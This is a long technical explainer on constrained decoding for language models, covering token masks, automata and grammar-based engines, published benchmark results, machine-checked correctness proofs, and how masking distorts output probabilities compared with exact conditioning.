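# Constrained decoding and the reliability of language-model reasoning

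## Tokens, masks and the kinds of rule a decoder can enforce

Constrained decoding is a family of methods for controlling a large language model's output as the model writes it. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate program, the decoder, picks one. In constrained decoding, the decoder first removes the tokens that would break a rule fixed in advance, or makes them less likely. The rule might come from a formal grammar, a list of permitted values, a database of known facts or a program that checks logical steps.

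Developers mostly use constrained decoding to get output that other software can read, such as JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. One misplaced comma can make a whole JSON answer unusable. Researchers have also tried using the technique to stop models from inventing facts and making faulty inferences, which is harder. They disagree about how well this works, partly because they use words like "valid", "correct" and "hallucination" differently.

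### From logits to text

Tokens are often shorter than words. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022), in *Prompting Is Programming*, split the sentence "She sells seashells by the seashore." into eleven tokens: common words stay whole, while "seashells" becomes "seas", "hell" and "s". For each token i in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit z_i. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

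p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n))

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Only differences between logits matter, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Many systems divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before this step. A temperature below one concentrates probability on the most probable tokens, and a temperature above one spreads it more evenly.

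The decoder can choose from this distribution in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, weighted by probability. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each one, and retains the most probable few. In every case, the decoder appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes new logits, and the cycle repeats until a special end token appears.

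Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, but the best continuation of A has probability 0.3 and the best continuation of B has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.18, while beam search with a width of two finds the text with probability 0.36. Even the most probable text may not be good. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) cites work on machine translation in which exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty sentence.

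### One masking step

The running example is a school arithmetic problem. A cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, so it ends up with 9. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) reproduces the problem with two model outputs. One gives 27 straight away, and the other gives 9 after written steps.

In this example with invented figures, a model with a vocabulary of five tokens is about to begin its reply. A rule requires the reply to be a single non-negative whole number.

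| Token | Logit | Original probability | Mask | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2.53 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | 1.79 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1.39 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.40 |
| - | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| { | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The mask holds a 1 for each token the rule permits and a 0 for each token it forbids. The permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, called the allowed mass and written Z_t for step t. Masking sets the probabilities of the forbidden tokens to zero and divides the others by Z_t, so the probability of 27 becomes 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60 and that of 9 becomes 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40. In practice, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, software sets the forbidden logits to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives the same result. If Z_t is zero, the decoder has no token to choose from.

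Masking doesn't change the relative probabilities of the tokens it allows, so 27 is still one and a half times as probable as 9. Without the mask, a greedy decoder would have written "The" and started a sentence. With the mask it writes 27, which obeys the rule but is wrong. Sampling with the mask would give the right answer, 9, 40 percent of the time. The mask may also have prevented a worked solution that began with "The" and ended in 9.

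The mask changes from step to step, because what may come next depends on what the model has already written. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) states that a correct decoder permits a token if and only if some continuation turns the extended text into a complete output that the grammar accepts. The end token is legal only when the text is already complete. A faulty implementation can let through a token that rules out any legal output, or block one that could still have led to a legal output.

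### Regular expressions, automata and grammars

A decoder can only apply a rule that is written in a form a machine can check. The simplest common notation is the regular expression, a pattern for strings of characters. For example, `[0-9]+` stands for one or more digits, so it matches "9" and "27" but not "-3" or "nine".

A finite automaton is a machine that checks such patterns. It has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads one character at a time. Two states are enough for `[0-9]+`. The machine begins in a start state, moves to an accepting state when it reads a digit, and stays there for each further digit. It has no move for any other character, so the text fails. Every regular expression, in the strict sense of the term, has an equivalent finite automaton.

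A context-free grammar is a set of replacement rules. Bhat and colleagues use a small one for sums with brackets, where N stands for a number and the vertical bar means "or":

- E → A | A + E
- A → N | ( E )

The derivation of (1+2)+3 starts from E, which becomes A + E. The A becomes ( E ), and the E inside the brackets expands into 1+2. The remaining E becomes 3. Because E can appear inside A, and A inside E, the rules can nest brackets to any depth.

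No finite automaton can check brackets nested to any depth, because it would have to store how many are open, and its only memory is its current state. If an automaton with ten states reads eleven opening brackets in a row, it must be in the same state at two different depths. It will then treat both cases alike, although they need different numbers of closing brackets. Parsers for context-free grammars solve this with a stack, a memory that can grow. Each opening bracket adds an item and each closing bracket removes one, so a parser for the bracketed-sum grammar can allow a closing bracket after `(1` but not after `1`.

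The difference between finite automata and context-free grammars matters for ordinary software because JSON objects can contain other JSON objects. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a web page description in which each element can contain more elements of the same type. OpenAI chose context-free grammars over automata to handle this nesting. If a developer caps the depth in advance, an automaton is enough, though it may need a great many states.

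These notations came into use with language models one after another. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) traces constrained decoding to work by Tromble and Eisner in 2006, and later researchers expressed their constraints as automata or as tree-shaped word lists. *PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) applied the idea to SQL, the standard database query language, with a parser that reads the query as the model writes it. According to *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022), PICARD saves time by checking only the most probable next tokens, and it drops candidates that contain a syntax error or name a table the database lacks. ServiceNow, whose researchers built the system, reports in *PICARD algorithm achieves state-of-the-art performance for text-to-SQL* that it reached 75.1 percent accuracy on Spider, a test with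 unfamiliar databases, against 68 to 71 percent for the next four systems. In 2022 Beurer-Kellner and colleagues introduced LMQL, a query language in which a developer writes a prompt as a short program and adds conditions such as "at most three words", which the system translates into masks. The 2023 paper on grammar-constrained decoding showed that grammars could describe the outputs of 14 language tasks, in most cases with a grammar rebuilt for each input. OpenAI added the technique to its commercial service in August 2024.

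### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

The notation a developer uses does not determine what the rule is about. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) sorts constraints into three kinds by what they exclude, and the apple problem can illustrate all three.

A *format constraint* fixes the shape of the output but not its content. For example, it might require a JSON object with one field, "answer", that holds any text. `{"answer": "9"}`, `{"answer": "27"}` and `{"answer": "lots"}` would then all be legal.

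A *validity constraint* excludes answers that cannot be right whatever the calculation gives. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, Nguyen and colleagues required a non-negative integer, which excludes "lots" and -3. In the cafeteria problem, a developer could also cap the answer at 29, since the cafeteria never had more than 23 + 6 = 29 apples. The wrong answer 27 would still pass. A careless cap of 5 would exclude the right answer, so constraints of this kind are justified only if they allow the true answer.

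A *reasoning constraint* limits the steps the model may write before its answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested a light one, which forces the output to open with "Let's think step by step". A stricter one could require each step to have the form "number, operator, number, equals, number". It would admit 23 − 20 = 4 as well as 23 − 20 = 3, unless the decoder also had a program to check the subtraction.

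Real rules often mix these kinds. In one of OpenAI's examples, a schema (a machine-readable description of the fields a JSON object must have) sets the layout of a database query and also restricts column names to a list of seven. The layout is a format constraint, and the list is a validity constraint. An experiment that switches such a schema on and off measures the combined effect of both constraints. Experiments usually compare constrained output with freeform generation, where no format is requested in the prompt or enforced by the decoder, so the prompt changes as well.

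### Legal output, right answers and hallucination

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) describes a request for a 30-minute meeting with someone called Leo. The constrained model produced a calendar entry in the required format, with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but with a duration of 180 minutes. Calendar software would accept the entry and book three hours. A tighter schema could have capped meetings at an hour, but no fixed schema can check the duration against what each user asked for. OpenAI likewise warned in its announcement that the model can still make mistakes inside the values of a JSON object.

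Studies of constrained decoding need several measures, and one can improve while another gets worse. The easiest to collect is the share of outputs that software can parse, but even this depends on each study's conventions. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) counts separately whether an output is JSON at all and whether it has the required fields and types. Nguyen and colleagues count an object as a failure if the model wraps it in the code markers of Markdown, a common formatting notation, though many programs could easily extract it.

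*Stay Within Your Bounds* and other papers measure fluency by perplexity. This measure averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the original, unmasked model gave each token, reverses the sign and takes the exponential. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it faced four equally likely tokens, and lower values count as more fluent. For a text of one token, perplexity is one divided by the token's probability. In the table above, the wrong answer, 27, counts as more fluent than the right answer, 9, because its perplexity is about 4.2 rather than 6.25.

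Answer accuracy is the share of final answers that match a reference, and it also depends on small choices in how answers are compared. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that strict comparison counted 10 correct outputs as errors, over differences as small as the full stop in "TechCorp Inc.". With such differences ignored, 13 real errors remained. For database queries, researchers usually run the query and check the result.

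The other two measures concern the route to the answer. A grounded path is a chain of stated facts that all appear in a given knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. The 2023 paper on grammar-constrained decoding restricted its triples to 2.7 million entities and 888 relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, but its grammar let any entity combine with any relation. Such a grammar would accept "Paris, capital of, Italy", which a path check would reject. Even a path check is limited, because a graph can contain errors and will lack many true facts.

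A sound step follows from the assumptions and earlier steps by the rules of a given logic. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) gives a comparable case from robot planning, where a well-formed plan can still place an object before grasping it. Sound steps do not guarantee a right answer. A model that misreads the purchase as 8 apples can write 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 8 = 11 without an error in arithmetic. Unsound steps can also reach the right answer, as in 23 − 20 = 4 followed by 4 + 6 = 9.

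The word "hallucination" covers different failures in different papers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for content that is factually incorrect or unsupported by the context provided. It includes logical inconsistency, where reasoning steps contradict each other or the final answer. *HAD* (2025) also includes failure to follow a required format. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Structured Outputs*, uses the phrase "hallucinating an invalid enum value" for producing a value outside a fixed list. Under the last two definitions, a mask that enforces the format or the list reduces hallucination even if it corrects no factual errors. The table shows what each measure can detect.

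| Measure | What counts as hallucination | What counts as logical inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Parseable output | A field or value that the schema does not contain | Nothing; two contradictory values can both parse |
| Fluency | Nothing directly; a false sentence can score well | Nothing directly |
| Answer accuracy | A wrong final answer, whatever its cause | Only an error that changes the final answer |
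| Grounded path | A stated fact that is absent from the graph | Facts that do not link up, or an answer the path does not lead to |
| Sound step | A premise that the problem does not supply | A step that does not follow from earlier ones, or contradicts them |

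## How a grammar or automaton becomes a list of allowed tokens

The vocabulary in the cafeteria example had five tokens, so the mask was easy to work out by eye. Real vocabularies are far larger. The three in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) range from 32,000 to 151,665 tokens. The decoder needs a new mask for each token it writes, so the software has to determine many times a second which tokens can still lead to a legal output.

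### The decoding loop

Most constrained decoders use the same loop, which Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) describe in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*. The loop relies on a checker, a program that stores the current position in the automaton or grammar.

1. Start with an empty output and put the checker in its start state.
2. Work out from the checker's state which tokens are allowed.
3. Run the model on the prompt and the output so far to get the logits.
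4. Mask all other tokens and pick one of those that remain.
5. If it is the end token, stop. Otherwise append it, update the checker's state and go back to step 2.

Step 2 can go wrong in two ways, and Bhat and colleagues define a property to rule out each. A mask is sound if every token it allows turns a legal prefix into another legal prefix. It is complete if it allows every token that does so. If the answer must be a whole number, a mask that allows only the token 9 is sound but not complete, while one that allows every token is complete but not sound. Unsound masks lead to malformed output, which a parser will catch. Incomplete masks are harder to notice because the output still parses even if the mask has removed the right answer.

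The obvious way to carry out step 2 is to append each token in turn and test the result. Willard and Louf (2023) point out in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* that the computation required then grows with the size of the vocabulary, and also with the length of the text if each test starts again from the first character. Their method is available in the open-source library Outlines, but the library's module for context-free grammars still tested tokens one at a time when Park and colleagues timed it. The module took more than 3 seconds per token with the smallest vocabulary and about 15 seconds with the largest.

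One shortcut is to let the model pick a token first and check only that one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this opportunistic masking. If the checker rejects the token, the decoder computes the full mask and picks again. The shortcut does not change the probabilities. A legal token with original probability p can come up on the first draw, or on the second after a rejection, so its total probability is

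p + (1 − Z_t) × p / Z_t = p / Z_t

For the token 27 in the cafeteria example, this gives 0.24 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.60, the same as with ordinary masking.

### From a character automaton to a token automaton

For regular expressions, software can do nearly all the computation before generation starts. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) describes a four-step construction. We can illustrate it with a rule that accepts an integer of one to three digits, and a vocabulary with the tokens `1`, `7`, `12`, `123`, `.` and the end token.

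The first step turns the rule into an automaton that reads characters. It has four states, numbered 0 to 3 by how many digits it has read. Each digit moves the automaton to the next state until it reaches state 3, which has no outgoing transitions. States 1, 2 and 3 are accepting.

The second step builds a transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads input. This one reads tokens and writes their characters, so when it reads `12` it writes a 1 and then a 2.

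In the third step, composition, the software feeds the transducer's output into the character automaton and merges the two into one machine that reads tokens. In the merged machine, `12` leads from state 0 to state 2, because the character automaton moves to state 1 on `1` and then to state 2 on `2`. State 2 has no edge for `12`, because the second character would be a fourth digit.

In the fourth step, which happens during generation, the decoder looks up the edges that leave the current state. Their labels are the allowed tokens. Once the decoder has picked a token, it follows the edge with that label to the next state. The table lists all the edges in the example.

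| Digits so far | `1` | `7` | `12` | `123` | `.` | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | to state 1 | to state 1 | to state 2 | to state 3 | blocked | blocked |
| 1 | to state 2 | to state 2 | to state 3 | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| 2 | to state 3 | to state 3 | blocked | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| 3 | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked | allowed |

After the model has written `12`, the machine is in state 2, and the allowed tokens are `1`, `7` and the end token. Either digit would complete a three-digit number, and the model may also stop because 12 is already a legal integer. The tokens `12` and `123` are not allowed because they would bring the number to four and five digits. The full stop is never allowed because no state has a move for it.

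Some automata also have dead states, from which no path leads to an accepting state. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls all other states live and defines the allowed tokens in state q as

V_valid(q) = { v : δ*(q, v) is live }

where δ*(q, v) is the state the automaton reaches from q after reading all the characters of token v. The end token needs a separate test, since it is legal only if q itself is accepting.

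A state can be live for characters but dead for tokens. Suppose a rule accepts only the text "12". The token `1` is a valid prefix, but the example vocabulary has no token `2`, so a model that chose `1` could never finish. It would have to choose the token `12` instead. Engines can avoid this problem by checking for dead states after composition. The problem also disappears if every character is a token, because the model can then spell out any legal string.

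Willard and Louf had already built a similar table more directly. Their program runs each token through the automaton from every state where it could start and records which states accept it. During generation, the decoder looks up the list for its current state, and the average lookup time does not depend on the size of the vocabulary. Koo and colleagues use standard automaton software, which cut the preparation time for a JSON schema from tens of seconds to a few milliseconds. The transducer depends only on the vocabulary and the character automaton only on the rule, so a developer can reuse either one.

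Rules that accept nearly any character, such as "any text without a line break", make the table very large because some states then have an edge for almost every token. Koo and colleagues replace these edges with a single edge that points to a precomputed mask.

They also tested whether their masks produced the required format on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Without a mask, 9 percent of responses from Google's Gemma-2B model and 65 percent from the larger Gemma-7B conformed to the schema. With a mask, all of them did. The experiment did not measure whether the answers were right.

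### Lists of legal strings

When the rule is a finite list of strings, such as product codes or place names, the decoder usually stores it as a trie, a tree in which strings that begin the same way share a path. If the allowed answers are "north", "northeast" and "south", a trie of characters has one branch for n and one for s, and the path for "northeast" continues from the end of "north". After "north", the model may write "east" or stop. The decoder checks only the branches below its current position, however long the list is.

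Tries of tokens are simpler to use but easier to get wrong. If the developer stores only one way of splitting each string, such as `north` followed by `east`, the mask will block `nor` as the first token, even though `nor`, `th` and `east` spell the same string. A trie of characters is a small automaton, so composing it with the tokenizer adds the missing splits. Researchers also use tries, built from entities or whole chains of facts, to restrict models to the contents of a knowledge graph.

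Koo and colleagues describe a related constraint, intended to reduce hallucination, that forces the model to copy a continuous stretch of a reference text, such as the user's message. A regular expression for this grows with the square of the text's length, because it has to list the possible stretches. An equivalent automaton grows only in proportion to the length, so their system builds the automaton directly. The mask guarantees that the words occur in the reference text, but the model can still copy the wrong passage.

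### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

Grammars for programming languages and data formats usually work with *terminals*, which are units such as numbers, names and brackets, rather than with single characters. A program called the lexer groups characters into terminals, and another called the parser then checks whether the terminals come in a legal order. Model tokens have different boundaries because the tokenizer derives them from the statistics of text. The token `x="` contains a variable name, an equals sign and the start of a quoted string, while a long name may take several tokens.

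A simple checker could forbid any token that crosses from one terminal into another. The model could still write every legal text with other tokens, but the restriction can change which text scores highest. Koo and colleagues give an invented example with two legal outputs, `foo(123)` and `bar(456)`. The model can write the first in two ways, with scores of 0.4 and 0.2, and the second in two ways, with scores of 0.3 and 0.1. With all four available, `foo(123)` has both the highest single score and the higher total. The ways that score 0.4 and 0.1 use tokens that cross a boundary, so forbidding those tokens leaves `bar(456)` ahead by 0.3 to 0.2. According to Koo and colleagues, Outlines applied this restriction to its grammars in 2024.

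Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy with two models, Mistral 7B and Llama-2 13B. They gave each model five examples and asked it to solve 400 GSM8K problems in JSON. The prompt requested JSON whether or not there was a mask, so the comparison isolates the effect of the decoder. Their own system, DOMINO, has a lookahead setting that controls how far a token may extend beyond the current terminal. With no lookahead it behaves like the simple checker, and with full lookahead it allows every legal token. Guidance and llama.cpp are two other open-source tools that can enforce a format. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B.

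| Decoding method | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 41.5% | 1.636 |
| DOMINO, no lookahead | 30.8% | not reported |
| Guidance, fixed template | 34.5% | 1.624 |
| llama.cpp grammar | 37.5% | 1.751 |
| Guidance, flexible spacing | 40.3% | 1.737 |
| DOMINO, full lookahead | 41.8% | 1.739 |

The simple checker lost almost 11 percentage points, and full lookahead recovered them. The final lead of 0.3 points over unmasked output is one problem in 400, so it is not evidence that masking improves accuracy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues read the outputs and found that tokens such as `},` were missing from the masks, which pushed the models into unusual spacing. Llama-2 could no longer write a list with more than one object, and its accuracy fell from 15.5 percent to zero. It scored 26.2 percent without masking in the paper's main comparison, so the two experiments must have differed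 somehow, but the fall to zero is clear from either unmasked score.

They also compared perplexities for a single request, which asked for one sentence in JSON about a man called Thomas Chapais. Unmasked output had a perplexity of 4.17. Output from templates, where the software inserts fixed text such as field names regardless of the model's predictions, had a perplexity between 24.50 and 26.75. The model would have been very unlikely to write those tokens itself. On GSM8K, however, perplexity was a poor guide to accuracy, since the fixed template had the lowest perplexity in the table and one of the worst scores.

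These results show damage from incomplete masks in small models from 2023. They do not show that a complete mask is harmless in general, and even an exact mask can change the relative probabilities of whole outputs.

### Stacks and precomputed tables

To allow tokens that straddle terminals in a context-free grammar, the checker has to track the lexer and the parser at the same time. The lexer may be partway through a terminal whose type is still undetermined. Willard and Louf give the example of "de" in Python, which could become the keyword `def` or a name such as `default`. The parser's stack can grow without limit, so no finite table can list the allowed tokens for every possible stack.

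GreatGramma (Park et al., 2025) splits the problem into a part that depends on the stack and a larger part that does not. Before generation, it runs every token through the lexer from every lexer state and records the sequence of terminals that could result. It also builds a reverse table that lists the tokens for each sequence. Many tokens share a sequence, so the parser considers far fewer cases than there are tokens.

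Suppose the model is constrained by the grammar for bracketed sums and has just written the digit 1, which might be a complete number or the start of a longer one. The table follows an example from Bhat and colleagues and uses N for a number.

| Next token | Terminals it leads to | After `1` | After `(1` | Depends on the stack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `2` | N | allowed | allowed | no |
| `+` | N + | allowed | allowed | no |
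| `1+` | N + | allowed | allowed | no |
| `(` | N ( | blocked | blocked | no |
| `)` | N ) | blocked | allowed | yes |
| `)+` | N ) + | blocked | allowed | yes |

GreatGramma can decide the first four rows before generation. If the parser can read a sequence with an empty stack, it can read it with any stack, because extra items underneath make no difference. This covers the first three rows. To find sequences that are never legal, the program removes the parser's stack, which makes the parser more permissive. If the parser still rejects a sequence, such as a number followed directly by an opening bracket, that sequence is never legal. The decoder has to check the real stack during generation only for the last two rows. It then uses the reverse table to turn the remaining sequences back into a list of tokens.

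GreatGramma took 34 seconds to prepare a simplified Java grammar for the 32,000-token vocabulary, then about 6 milliseconds to compute each mask. SynCode, an earlier system that also builds its tables in advance, needed almost ten minutes to prepare. It enumerated all combinations of terminals up to a fixed length, including many that no token could produce.

The method also shares a limitation of ordinary lexers, which always take the longest match. In Java, such a lexer reads the two closing brackets in `List<List<T>>` as the single terminal `>>`, but the parser needs two terminals, so GreatGramma would reject this legal code. The Java grammar used in the tests omits such types, which avoids the problem.

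### A machine-checked proof and the bugs it exposed

Bhat and colleagues, including two of GreatGramma's designers, have proved that its method computes a sound and complete mask after every legal prefix, and that the checker allows the end token exactly when the output is already complete. They wrote the proof in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. They show that the precomputed tables are correct, that the two stack shortcuts are valid, and that a correct decision at each step gives a correct set of prefixes overall.

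The theorem assumes that no terminal or token is empty, that every single character is also a token, and that neither the lexer nor the parser has dead states. Its most restrictive assumption is that the language has a universal separator, a whitespace character that ends any terminal before it and that the parser ignores. Without one, neighbouring terminals can run together, as when the numbers 1 and 2 become 12. The separator ensures that the lexer can always finish the current terminal and start whichever comes next, so the tables need only one terminal of lookahead beyond what a token completes. Languages in which whitespace carries meaning, such as Python and YAML, may not satisfy this assumption.

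While writing the proof, the group found an error in the original GreatGramma paper. It affects terminals such as `(ab)*a`, which stands for any number of repetitions of "ab" followed by a final "a". The automaton for this terminal moves from the start state to an accepting state on "a", and back to the start state on "b". To accept an empty output, the published construction let the model end its output whenever the automaton was in the start state. The automaton is back in that state after "ab", so the checker would let the model stop there even though "ab" is incomplete. Bhat and colleagues fixed this with a separate start state that the automaton never returns to in the middle of a terminal.

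Other engines had worse problems when Park and colleagues tested them in early 2025. SynCode blocked legal tokens in the Go grammar. XGrammar, another widely used engine, could not compile the Java grammar, and it crashed or went into an endless loop on the Python and Go grammars. Later versions may have fixed these faults, but the faults still matter when interpreting experiments from that period, because a faulty mask rather than the constraint itself could have caused a drop in accuracy under "constrained decoding".

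The proof covers only the checker written in Lean, so this doubt remains for other software. Part of that checker uses a slow search, chosen because it was easy to verify. Each new grammar also needs its own proof that the theorem's assumptions hold. Bhat and colleagues supplied one for a simple form of JSON, where the theorem guarantees that a string value has its quotation marks, regardless of the string's content.

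### Legal prefixes that never end

A sound mask ensures that the model can still finish, but not that it will. The theorem in *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) explicitly covers only outputs that stop with the end token, all of which belong to the grammar. Under the rule `[0-9]+`, a model can keep adding legal digits forever. The rule for one to three digits does force an ending, because state 3 allows only the end token.

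In practice, developers cap the number of output tokens, and the cap can cut off a JSON object before its closing bracket. This may be one reason only 96.8 percent of Mistral's outputs were well formed when DOMINO was tested on GSM8K with full lookahead.

A mask can also take the token limit into account. *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that also blocks any token that would leave too few tokens to reach a legal ending. Suppose a model is writing a bracketed sum with one-character tokens and may use six, including the end token. After `((` it has four left, just enough for a digit, two closing brackets and the end token. A third opening bracket would be grammatical, but the mask blocks it because the model would then need five more tokens and have only three. This guarantees a complete output, but it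 can force the model to end its output before it has finished its calculation.

### How much work a mask requires

Different grammars can describe exactly the same set of strings. Alpay and Senturk prove that such grammars always give the same masks, since a mask depends only on which strings are legal. The work needed to compute the mask can still differ widely. They compare two grammars for strings of the letters a and b, where ε stands for the empty string:

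- S → aS | bS | ε
- S₀ → S | ε, with S → SS | a | b

Two grammars can both accept every possible string but derive them differently. Suppose the first builds a string one letter at a time, and a checker does only constant work per letter. If the second can split a string anywhere into two parts, it has five ways to derive a string of four letters and 4,862 ways to derive one of ten.

For the second grammar, Alpay and Senturk prove a lower bound on the work per token. The letter at position t creates t(t − 1)/2 new ways of splitting some part of the string, which is 4,950 at the hundredth letter. An engine that records them all must do work proportional to t² for that letter, and to n³ for a string of n letters.

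The bound applies only to engines that keep every possible parse in a form they can list quickly, which masking doesn't require. In the second grammar, a, b and the end token are always allowed, so an engine that recognised this could skip the work. The theorem therefore doesn't set a general lower limit on how much computation masking needs. Its practical lesson is that people who write grammars can sometimes make decoding much faster by removing ambiguity, without changing the masks.

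### Grammars that change during decoding

All the grammars so far were fixed before the model began to write. A fixed grammar can require a name in a certain position, but no context-free grammar can require that the name match one declared earlier if the number of possible names is unlimited. Zhang and colleagues describe a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, writing code in TileLang, a language for programs that run on graphics processors. The model passed `ictensor_q_newQ` to a matrix multiplication. The line was grammatical, but the program could not run because no earlier line had declared that name.

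Their system rebuilds part of the grammar as the model writes. Each time the model completes a declaration, the system adds the new name to a list. When the model needs to write a name, the system puts the current list into the grammar and computes a mask from it. If the model has declared `A_shared` and `B_shared`, it can write only those two names there. The list can also come from outside the text, such as from the columns of a database or the branches of a software project. Using the list replaces a format constraint ("some name") with a validity constraint ("one of these names").

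Zhang and colleagues prove that a developer cannot prepare all the necessary grammars in advance and switch between them if names can be arbitrarily long. There are infinitely many possible sets of declared names, but a finite collection of grammars contains only finitely many lists of allowed names, so two different sets must share a list. If {A} and {A, B} share one, for example, that list either contains B and allows an undeclared name when only A is declared, or lacks B and blocks a legal name when both are declared.

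In a test with database queries, all 90 outputs used a nonexistent column when the grammar accepted any identifier as a column name. Masks built from the real column names made this error impossible. On Zhang and colleagues' set of SQL problems, the share of queries that returned the right result rose from 76 to 100 percent. They used a subset of problems selected to control for difficulty, so the gain may differ on other queries.

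The guarantee depends on a correct list and a correct engine. Zhang and colleagues assume that the engine's masks match the grammar, which they support with tests but do not prove. If the list is empty, their system accepts any identifier, so the guarantee doesn't hold there. Even with a correct list, the model can choose the wrong name, such as the age column when the question is about country.

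## What mathematical proofs show about masked output

If the engine works correctly, every finished output is legal. But the mask also changes how probable each legal output is, and several groups have proved theorems about this change. Two of the results are that masking distorts the relative probabilities of legal outputs and that it can't make a legal right answer less likely. These are compatible because the first compares masked output with the model's unmasked distribution restricted to legal outputs, while the second compares it with the full unmasked distribution.

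### Masking is not exact conditioning

Exact conditioning keeps the model's complete legal outputs in their original proportions and discards everything else. A simple way to do this is to let the model write without a mask, throw away any illegal output and start again. Alpay and Senturk prove with a small example that masking gives a different result.

In their example, the only legal outputs are "a" and "ba". The model's first token is `a` with probability 0.6 and `b` with probability 0.4. After `a`, the model stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise adds a second `a`, which makes the output illegal. After `b`, it writes `a` with probability 0.01 and otherwise adds a second `b`. After "ba", it always stops. Without a mask, the model writes "a" with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "ba" with 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004.

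Exact conditioning divides both figures by their sum, 0.064. Masking does not change the probabilities at the first step, because both tokens can still lead to a legal output. It then forces the only legal continuation.

| Output | Original model | Masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.9375 |
| ba | 0.004 | 0.40 | 0.0625 |
| anything illegal | 0.936 | 0 | 0 |

In the original model "a" is 15 times as probable as "ba", and exact conditioning preserves that ratio. Masking reduces it to 1.5.

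The reason becomes clear from the formula for a whole output. Masking divides by the allowed mass at every step, so a legal output y of T tokens, with original probability P(y), ends up with probability

P(y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

For "a" the allowed masses are 1 and 0.1, which gives 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6. For "ba" they are 1, 0.01 and 1, which gives 0.004 / 0.01 = 0.4. Exact conditioning divides every output's probability by the same number, while masking divides each by the product of its own allowed masses. A smaller product gives a larger boost, so masking favours outputs like "ba", which the model would rarely have finished legally. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) derive the masking formula in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* but draw the opposite conclusion, that masking pushes the model towards prefixes that are easy to keep legal.

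### The correct weight for each token

To match exact conditioning, the decoder would have to look ahead. Let h(s) be the probability that the original model, continuing from the prefix s without a mask, ends in a legal output. In the example h is 0.1 after `a`, 0.01 after `b`, and 0.064 before the model has written anything. The probability that the next token is v *and* the output turns out legal is p(v | s) × h(sv), where sv is the prefix with v added. Bayes' rule divides this by the probability that the output turns out legal at all:

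exact probability of v = p(v | s) × h(sv) / h(s)

For `b` as the first token, this gives 0.4 × 0.01 / 0.064 = 0.0625, the figure in the table. Mathematicians call this reweighting a Doob h-transform. A decoder that applies it at every step produces whole outputs in the right proportions, because each h in a numerator cancels with the h in the next denominator, leaving only P(y) / 0.064.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, had derived the same weight under the name "expected future grammaticality". They observed that masking amounts to replacing every non-zero h with 1. A mask therefore depends only on whether a token can lead to a legal output, not on how likely the model is to produce one after that token. Alpay and Senturk prove that a masking step matches exact conditioning only if h is equal for all allowed tokens.

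Park and colleagues also show the effect with a real model. Their grammar accepts the string 00000 and any string of five binary digits that starts with 1. When they asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string that ends in 1, it complied about 90 percent of the time without a constraint but only 30 percent of the time under the grammar. The model gave 0 and 1 about equal probability as the first digit, and after a 0 the mask allowed only 00000, which does not end in 1. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyze the same grammar for a model that chooses every digit at random. Exact conditioning gives each of the 17 legal strings a probability of 1/17, while masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

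### How large the distortion can be

Alpay and Senturk bound the distortion at a single step by a ratio they call Γ, the largest h among the allowed tokens divided by the smallest. The ratio of a token's masked probability to its exact probability equals the average h of the allowed tokens, weighted by their masked probabilities, divided by that token's own h. The average can't exceed the largest h, and the token's own h can't be below the smallest, so no token's masked probability is more than Γ times its exact probability.

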